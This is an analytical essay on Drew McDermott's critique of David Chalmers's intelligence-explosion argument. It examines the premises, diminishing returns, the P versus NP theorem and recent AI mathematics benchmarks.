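# Drew McDermott's Reply to David Chalmers on the Singularity

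## What did Chalmers argue, and where did McDermott stand?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to machines far more intelligent than any person. In 2012 the journal published commentaries on his article by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, rejected the argument in a six-page commentary, and Chalmers replied to him and the other commentators later that year. The following account of McDermott's position is second-hand because it relies on Chalmers's reply and on summaries by other readers, who may have left out qualifications that McDermott made.

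The idea under dispute goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can make one more intelligent than any that humans can make. If humans made the first machine, it can therefore make one more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor.

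Chalmers uses the word "singularity" only for the process Good described, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, though other writers use it more loosely, sometimes for any runaway technological change. He distinguishes this process from a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones in less time. Either could happen without the other, and for the purposes of the argument, running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

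### The premises

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. The equivalence premise: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
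3. The amplification premise: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. The conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters". These deadlines are loose by the standards of the singularity's advocates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The loose deadlines make his argument harder to attack, because the slow progress of AI up to 2010 counts against Kurzweil's dates but hardly against a forecast in centuries.

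A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, or a decision to stop by people or the AI systems themselves. Chalmers is careful to keep the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be close to a tautology. Under his definition, someone who thinks humanity will destroy itself first can accept every premise, but someone who thinks AI+ would lack the capacity to build AI++ has to reject one.

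The argument also requires a way to compare the intelligence of different systems. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that a single measure exists, and he considers only behaviour, so a system with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, he argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to do it much faster. After reading the commentaries, he made the evolutionary argument secondary and relied mainly on the one from brain simulation.

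### From AI to AI+

Chalmers's case for the extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will give AI+. Both of these steps follow from the definition, so the open question is whether an extendible method will produce the first AI.

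Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction does it all the time, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain on a computer, has the same drawback, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible to Chalmers, since programmers improve almost every program they write and can refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer. He adds that if a method such as emulation did come first, fast emulated researchers or a better understanding of the brain would probably help people find an extendible method soon afterwards.

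An opponent could answer that humans are at or near a peak in the space of possible minds, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, but offers no proof against either.

### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. Let AI1 be the first AI+, AI0 its creator (human or artificial), and δ (delta) the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. Each later AI in the sequence is defined as one that the previous AI created and that is significantly more intelligent than the previous AI.

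The induction's one substantive assumption is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. AI1 exceeds AI0 by δ, so it can create a system at least δ above the best that AI0 could create. Since AI0 created AI1, AI1 is no higher than that best. The new system is therefore at least δ above AI1 and qualifies as AI2. Absent defeaters, AI1 will build it. The same reasoning leads from AI2 to AI3, and because every step is at least δ, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

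The number of steps this takes depends on the scale. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If AI0 is at the human level and each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the forty-ninth generation passes that level. The process therefore has to work for only one type of system that humans can start, and only over a limited number of generations.

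Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works on one measure, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. For example, if each machine scores ten points higher than the last, the logarithms of their scores rise by less and less, although the machines are the same. He therefore accepts only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its usual meaning. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on intuitions about minds that nobody has met.

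Chalmers calls the substantive assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and says denying it is perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to respond. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because each generation gains less than the one before, or because greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer.

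He also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that any single quantity deserves the name. Let G be a measure of some specific capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a given system is able to build into another. G is self-amplifying for humans if two conditions hold:

- Humans can build something that exceeds them in G.
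- Along the line of successors, any rise in G brings at least a proportionate rise in G′.

Suppose AI1 has δ times as much G as AI0. By the proportionality condition, the best system AI1 can build has at least δ times as much G as the best system AI0 could build. Since AI0 could build AI1, AI1 can build a system with at least δ times its own G, and G grows by at least that factor with each generation. People may care little about G for its own sake, so Chalmers adds that G must correlate with capacities they do care about, such as the ability to do science.

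This version of the argument might fail because of three kinds of obstacles. Structural obstacles, such as upper limits and diminishing returns, make self-amplification fail. Correlation obstacles arise if the capacity that grows explosively has little to do with anything that matters. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expected that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be motivation, with people or machines choosing not to continue.

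### McDermott and the symposium

McDermott spent his career in AI, the field whose future Chalmers was forecasting. According to Beecher & Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott* (2022), an obituary, he took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined the Yale faculty in 1976, retired in 2018 and died on May 25, 2022. He was best known for work on planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and he led the group that drew up a standard language for describing planning problems. He had no objection in principle to thinking machines, and his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001) set out a computational account of consciousness.

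He did have a long record of criticising his own colleagues. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, placed the field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", while defending its readiness to explore weird ideas as the only way to make progress. Thirty years later McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, took on Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an answer in the same journal in 2007, and Proulx (2007), summarising Goertzel's article, lists three of McDermott's criticisms:

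- Kurzweil gives no proof that a singularity is at hand.
- Scanning a brain into a computer would not bring an understanding of intelligence.
- It is unrealistic to suppose that machines will augment their capacities without limit.

Goertzel found McDermott's case against self-improving AI unconvincing. He thought Kurzweil had described one plausible future well but with too much confidence. He proposed another route, in which AI systems learn language and social habits from human players in online virtual worlds.

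McDermott's 2006 criticisms apply only partly to Chalmers. Chalmers did not claim that a singularity was imminent, and he had already conceded something close to McDermott's point about brain scanning when he granted that emulation alone would not lead to AI+. The complaint about improvement without limit does apply, and McDermott returned to it in 2012. Chalmers thanks McDermott, among others, for comments on the 2010 article, so the two had been in contact about the argument before it was published.

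According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the symposium began at a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Chalmers had lectured there on the singularity, and he and Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret became guest editor, and enough commentaries came in to fill two double issues, both dated 2012. McDermott's commentary appeared in the earlier issue, and Chalmers's reply appeared in the later one (pages 141 to 167).

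In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counts 26 articles and sorts most of them by attitude. About four endorse the singularity outright, and eleven or so lean towards it or discuss it with sympathy. Three are mildly sceptical, and about seven express what he calls wholehearted scepticism. He thinks only three of those seven writers, Selmer Bringsjord, Arkady Plotnitsky and McDermott, engage his arguments in detail. Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubts the equivalence premise because the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Bringsjord, a philosopher, uses the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful computational class.

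McDermott grants more than either of them. By Chalmers's account, he allows that AI+ could exist, even hundreds of such systems, and says it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the highest level possible. But he denies that Chalmers has shown how AI+ would lead to AI++, and he sees little reason to think AI++ is possible at all. He argues that a series of ever-smaller gains approaches a limit, and that no method of making AI can be extended forever. Awret instead places him under the extension premise, as a critic of all the extendible methods Chalmers proposes. The two summaries are hard to reconcile, since a writer who rejected the extension premise outright would have no reason to allow AI+. McDermott may, however, have thought the argument for that premise was poor but its conclusion true.

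Awret also reports that McDermott expected "structural defeaters" more than motivational ones. That phrase misuses Chalmers's vocabulary, in which a structural obstacle is not a defeater. If AI+ systems lack the capacity to build much better successors, AI++ will not appear even without defeaters such as wars, bans or reluctance, and the amplification premise is false as stated.

The journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article, and a corrected version came out later. Chalmers does not say in his reply which version he is answering, so when he quotes McDermott and criticizes the wording, he may be criticizing a sentence that McDermott later changed.

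McDermott also thought the subject was a poor use of attention. He considered environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, more important to discuss. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly complained in the symposium that society's dependence on the Internet deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there were even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands for the Internet and millions for the environment. This seems right as an answer to anyone who wants the subject dropped, but it depends on the 1 percent figure, and a reader whom McDermott had persuaded that AI++ is probably impossible would want to know where that figure came from. Even that reader might want some of the hundred to keep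 studying the subject, because the AI+ systems that McDermott accepted as possible would be more intelligent than any human being.

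## Does the argument fail if each gain is smaller than the last?

McDermott's formal objection is to the amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. In the sentence that Chalmers quotes, McDermott calls the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Every machine in such a series is more intelligent than the one that built it, and the series can go on forever, but no machine exceeds a certain level of intelligence. If that level is below AI++, the series will never produce AI++.

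Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also argues that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed level. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and intelligence never more than doubles. That limit assumes the first improvement adds half the starting level. If it added a tenth, intelligence would approach only 1.2 times the starting level.

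### The reply from the definition of δ

Chalmers answers that McDermott overlooked the definition of δ. Under that definition, each later system in the series must exceed its creator by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own, so the gains cannot shrink towards zero.

This is logically correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that anything will fit it. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, and the best machine it can build is only 5 percent more intelligent than itself. That machine falls short of δ, so it is not AI2 and the series ends at AI1. The reply therefore makes the inference to AI++ valid, but the argument now depends entirely on the premise that each system will in fact produce a significantly better one. That premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that design capacity keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers agrees that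 an opponent can question the premise, but he objects that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so.

The objection works better against Good's original version of the argument. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", without saying how much better. It does not follow from this alone that the machines will ever reach a given level, and McDermott's series of shrinking gains is a counterexample. Chalmers fixed this by introducing δ, but his argument therefore needs a stronger premise.

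### When shrinking gains still reach AI++

A limit does not by itself rule out superintelligence, because the limit may be very high. Suppose the starting level is 1 and anything above 100 counts as superintelligence, as Chalmers suggests. Each gain is a percentage of the level already reached, so the gains compound.

| Gain at each step | Limit | Step at which the level passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
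| 10% every time | none | 49th |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | about 1.21 | never |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on, each 1% smaller than the last | about 17,000 | 65th |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on (10% divided by the step number) | none | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The gains in the first row are constant. If each gain is instead half the last, the level is 1.206 after five steps, and all the later steps together add less than 0.01. Chalmers used these figures in 2010 to illustrate diminishing returns, so he had considered this kind of failure before McDermott raised it.

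In the third row, each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the gains also shrink exponentially and there is a limit, as McDermott said. But the limit is more than 170 times as high as the level that counts as superintelligence, and the series passes that level only 16 steps later than it would with constant gains. The same can happen if the gains are amounts added rather than percentages. If the first gain adds 0.1 and each later one is 0.1 percent smaller than the one before, the level approaches 101 and passes 100 after about 4,600 steps.

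The third row is awkward for Chalmers too. The second gain is already smaller than the first, so his premise is false, yet AI++ still arrives. Choosing a smaller δ does not help much. Even with the best choice of minimum gain for this series, multiplying it over the steps that meet it guarantees a level of only about 38. His premise is sufficient for AI++ but far from necessary, so refuting it does not refute the conclusion.

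In the fourth row, by contrast, the gains shrink forever but the level still rises without limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, explains why using the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows past every number although its terms shrink towards zero. This gives little support to someone who expects a singularity, because the growth is so slow. Doubling the level takes about a thousand times as many steps as the process has already run. After 100 steps the level is still below 1.7. At one step per second, reaching a level of 100 would take nearly two trillion years.

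A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a similar pattern. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it never stops growing, but its growth is barely faster than linear. The post's author finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, though he grants that nobody can know for sure.

So whether a series has a limit is not enough to determine whether it reaches AI++. One of the series with a limit reaches AI++ within the roughly 100 generations Chalmers had in mind, while one of the series without a limit never gets there in practice. The outcome depends on how high the limit is and how many steps it takes to get near the required level. Ord (2026) takes a similar view of his own equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He expects something to stop explosive growth eventually, but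 if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth can still describe most of the rise.

The length of each step also matters, because Chalmers's premise puts AI++ within decades of AI+. Sixty-five steps in thirty years would leave about five and a half months for each. Chalmers expects the later steps to go quickly because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The length of a step, or "generation time", is central to Ord's analysis, and he thinks faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it.

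An observer of the first two generations would have trouble telling a process that leads to superintelligence from one that does not, even with a perfect measure of intelligence. The second and fourth rows both begin with gains of 10 and 5 percent, and the first and third differ by only a tenth of a percentage point at the second step.

### Chalmers's case against early diminishing returns

In 2010 Chalmers argued that the gains might grow rather than shrink, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He wrote that a 10 percent increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and that the next generation would then gain significantly more than 10 percent. As an example, he suggests that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, did not have an enormously greater capacity for design than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer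 while the average person designs nothing of importance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes how brief this support is.

The example makes it plausible that small differences between designers can produce large differences between designs, but it is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis. The thesis is about the intelligence of the systems that designers can build, and the computer was not more intelligent than Turing. The example also covers only a single step within the human range. McDermott's series allows for a large first step, so we can't infer from the example what happens at the fifth or the twentieth.

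Chalmers also considers whether progress could get stuck. "Hill-climbing" improves a design by making small changes and keeping those that help. It can end at the top of a low hill, where every small change makes the design worse although much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this is less likely for intelligence because the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of paths through it. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", going straight to a promising region they see some distance away. He allows that some regions may be out of reach of both methods, but he thinks the two together can get us far beyond ordinary human capacities.

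Engineers do leap in this way. The jet engine, for example, did not come from small adjustments to a propeller. Hill-leaping is therefore a good answer to someone who infers that all progress must stall because one method has stalled. It is a weaker answer to McDermott's objection, because it leaves open how much each leap gains. If designers find the easiest leaps first, each leap could gain less than the last, just as each small step could.

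Chalmers's remaining argument is that intelligence can probably go far beyond the human level. Evolution had no goal of maximising intelligence, so he would find it extremely surprising if its "meanderings" had come close to the limits of what computation allows. He compares this with McDermott's concession about the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

The argument that there is room above human intelligence is the most persuasive of the three, but it doesn't show that there is enough room for AI++. If the limit were five times the human level, evolution would have stopped well short of it, but AI++ would still be impossible if it requires a hundred times human intelligence. Walsh likewise sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit must be far above it.

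Chalmers reports a case in which this pattern of reasoning looks doubtful. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. A "superteacher" could then teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. He adds that a defender of the singularity can argue that AI design is different. That is a fair response, but the defender then needs evidence about AI design in particular, because the argument has the same form in both cases.

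Chalmers complains that McDermott did not address his discussion of diminishing returns. He is also mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. According to Awret, one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, at least touched on it when he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly challenges the thesis. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander addresses two other points but not this one.

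McDermott's objection does not show that the argument is invalid, because of δ, but it does describe a way the thesis might be false. Chalmers's replies make that possibility less likely without ruling it out. To refute the thesis, McDermott would have to show that gains shrink quickly enough for intelligence to level off well short of AI++, which the sentence Chalmers quotes does not attempt.

### Speed and numbers

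Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, so he offers a fallback. Even if no algorithm can be much more intelligent than a human being, machines could still be much faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which is about 158 million times as fast. Chalmers thinks this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. The difference would be greater still if hundreds of AI+ systems, which McDermott allows, replaced the geniuses. Chalmers concludes that something quite close to a singularity is in prospect even on McDermott's assumptions.

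This conclusion is in tension with the 2010 article, in which Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, another contribution to the symposium, Hutter (2012) tries to separate speed explosions from intelligence explosions. Chalmers grants in reply that the line is hard to draw. He suggests distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as "intelligence". The choice of word makes little difference to anyone who cares mainly about what the machines could do, but it matters to the dispute with McDermott, who could accept the fallback and still be right that the original argument fails.

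Walsh objects to relying on speed, adapting a point from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers's example starts with geniuses, however, and people can solve many problems in five years that they cannot solve in a day. The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every missing ability, but it doesn't show which abilities a team of AI+ systems would lack. A more practical difficulty is that much of the Manhattan Project's work was building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. A faster mind could finish the calculations in a second but would still have to wait for this physical work.

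Adding researchers also has diminishing returns. Ord describes a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many would produce only ten times as much. Ord also observes that economic models in which AI labour becomes ever cheaper and more plentiful describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since the same AI systems could also work on making AI more intelligent.

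A recent mathematical result gives some idea of what large numbers of AI systems can do. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without bound in a finite time. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026), OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents on the problem for about 88 hours, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. That would be about a century of continuous work if every agent had run the whole time, but some joined partway through. OpenAI said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

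The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had been applying the same strategy to a related set of equations, and Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that its employees or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on methods developed by the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

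The result fits Chalmers's fallback because many systems working in parallel did in days what mathematicians had failed to do in decades. But it does not show how much of the success came from the number of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the agents used a new model, significantly more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra, and that people steered the work by assigning versions of the problem and passing useful findings between groups. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group of agents on the same problem. The case also does not show agents raising intelligence from one generation to the next by their own efforts. They were working on a theorem, and the improved model they were given partway through came from OpenAI's continued training of the original one.

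## Must the method that produces AI be extendible without limit?

McDermott also attacked Chalmers's case for the extension premise, which assumes that people will build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. According to Awret, McDermott argued against all three methods Chalmers proposed: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also thought direct programming might not be extendible, yet he expected self-improving programs of his own design to start an intelligence explosion. Ruling out one method therefore does little to weaken Chalmers's argument. His premise is in doubt only if nobody can improve the method that produces the first AI and nobody finds a better one soon afterwards.

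McDermott extended his doubts to hardware. Engineers could improve a machine step by step if small changes to its design always made small changes to its performance. In Awret's summary, McDermott denied that hardware design works like this and held that breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable, so there is no guarantee of another one. This is a fair objection to the word "easily" in the definition of an extendible method, but a weaker one to the premise, which allows decades for the extension and doesn't require anyone to know when a breakthrough will come. Programmers can also find better algorithms for the machines they already have.

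### A small extension is enough for AI+

In his reply, Chalmers attributes to McDermott the more general claim that no method is extendible without limits. Chalmers does not dispute this, but he says his argument never relied on unlimited extension. In his argument, extendible methods matter only for getting from AI to AI+, where "small finite extendibility is enough", and play no part in the step from AI+ to AI++.

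He is right about AI+. Suppose an average person scores 1 on some measure of intelligence, the most intelligent person scores 2, and a certain method of building AI can reach 3 but go no further. That method still produces AI+ despite its limit.

How far people must extend a method depends on how wide the range of human intelligence is. Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that it is very narrow in absolute terms. For example, people can repeat between about three and seven digits in reverse order. But the highest figure is still more than double the lowest, and a memory test does not measure how much harder it is to build a machine at the top of the human range than one in the middle.

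Chalmers is also right that his 2010 argument for AI++ does not mention extendible methods. In that argument, each system can build its successor by any means. He doubts that any single method will lead all the way from AI to AI++, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding better ones. A limit on every method does not imply a limit on the whole series. In computer hardware, for example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors each had limits, but computers kept getting faster as engineers replaced relays with tubes and tubes with transistors.

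But the series might have a limit anyway. Chalmers says the new methods will come "as a consequence of their greater intelligence". This assumes something close to the proportionality thesis, so the objection about shrinking gains applies to new methods too.

### The theorem about P and NP

McDermott (2012) went further in *Theorem (informal statement)*, a companion note to his commentary, stating that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

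P and NP are classes of problems in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the usual definitions. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for n objects the time grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

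Suppose a host wants to invite exactly half the people on a list and wants all the guests to be friends with one another.

| People on the list | Possible groups of guests | Pairs to check in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 45 |
| 40 | about 138 billion | 190 |
| 100 | about 10²⁹ | 1,225 |

Checking a proposed group is quick, even for a long list. But a computer that tested a billion groups a second would need more than three trillion years to try every group of 50 from a list of 100. There are faster methods, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time for every list.

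The host's problem is "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for everything else in NP, proving that P = NP. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is another NP-complete problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), says there are tens of thousands of such problems.

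Researchers generally think that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ. Fortnow considers this a major result but writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it does not provide a technique for separating P from NP.

According to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, McDermott made the idea of an extendible method precise. Each round of improvement must produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and the required size grows with the number of rounds.

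Such a method could mean that P = NP. One could solve the host's problem for a list of any length by running enough rounds of improvement to get a program that handles lists of that length, and then running that program. If the rounds are also quick, the whole procedure takes polynomial time. So if P and NP differ, as most researchers think, no such method exists.

Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but objected that McDermott's definition demands too much. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which it can do without being able to solve every problem in an NP-complete class in polynomial time. Muehlhauser sent this rebuttal to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it.

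The rebuttal seems right to me only if one separates two points, because the definition fails in two ways.

People fail McDermott's test because they cannot reliably solve the host's problem for long lists, so a machine need not pass it to outperform them. The theorem also concerns what happens as the rounds continue without end. P ≠ NP does not rule out success for any fixed number of rounds, because a program could in principle store the answer for every list of up to 100 people. The table would be impossibly large, but that obstacle is practical and does not follow from P ≠ NP. A method that worked for ten rounds and then failed would be consistent with the theorem, and ten rounds might be enough for AI+.

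### Worst cases and useful performance

Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, they take the largest number of steps an algorithm needs on any input of a given size and look at how that number grows as the size increases. In practice, people usually care about typical inputs, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough.

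Branwen's essay gives the shortest-tour problem as an example. It is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, but programs have found the best possible tour through as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, a program had come within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length by 2007. Engineers can also change the task, for example by having a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker follow lines and barcode tags on the floor.

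Branwen also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. Aaronson writes that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, provided they were better than ours. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances in computing are already delivering most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

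A theoretical breakthrough can likewise lack any practical effect. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Even the best version of the algorithm in OpenAI's paper is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and no computer could store an input that large.

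The difficulty of designing intelligence is more relevant to Chalmers's argument than the difficulty of 3-SAT. Branwen discusses the writer Ramez Naam's argument that this difficulty probably rises faster than intelligence. In a model by one of Naam's readers, a designer with intelligence 1 can build a system with intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a system grows with the square of its intelligence, the next systems have intelligence of about 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. On these assumptions there would be AI+ but no AI++, which is close to McDermott's view.

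Branwen objects that Naam holds computing power fixed, although an AI system could acquire more. If design work is intelligence multiplied by computing power, intelligence in this model can keep doubling, but only if computing power also doubles with each generation. Whether that is possible depends on chips, energy and money, and P ≠ NP does not settle it.

### Has anyone extended a method far enough?

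McDermott agreed with the rebuttal only about the theorem. A reader pointed out to Muehlhauser that McDermott had also criticised Chalmers for not showing that existing methods are "extendible enough". Muehlhauser granted that the rebuttal did not cover everything in the article but said Chalmers's reply was adequate. However, that reply shows only that a small extension would be enough, not that any actual method allows one.

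Machine learning now provides some evidence. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest problems take a specialist several days.

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved 3 of its 48 problems, or 6.25 percent (Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98 percent for *GPT-6 Astra*, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems of the revised Tier 4, or 97.6 percent.

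The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so some early models may have lost points to faulty questions. These faults cannot explain most of the rise, because even if the best model in 2025 missed all 19 faulty problems, it solved only 3 of the other 29, or about 10 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the limit on how much text a model could process per problem was also raised tenfold in November 2025, so later models could do more work on each problem.

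OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That is a reason for caution, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55 percent) than on those it had (25 percent). A model that misses only one problem must have solved nearly all of the problems Epoch AI held back.

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and on reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for successful attempts. Both are forms of machine learning, one of the methods McDermott doubted. In 14 months, developers using machine learning went from building systems that failed almost all of these problems to building systems that solved almost all of them.

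One way of extending the method, running the same model repeatedly, did reach a limit. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Developers got much further by training new models. This is how Chalmers expected progress to continue past the limits of any one method, although here companies run by people found the next step.

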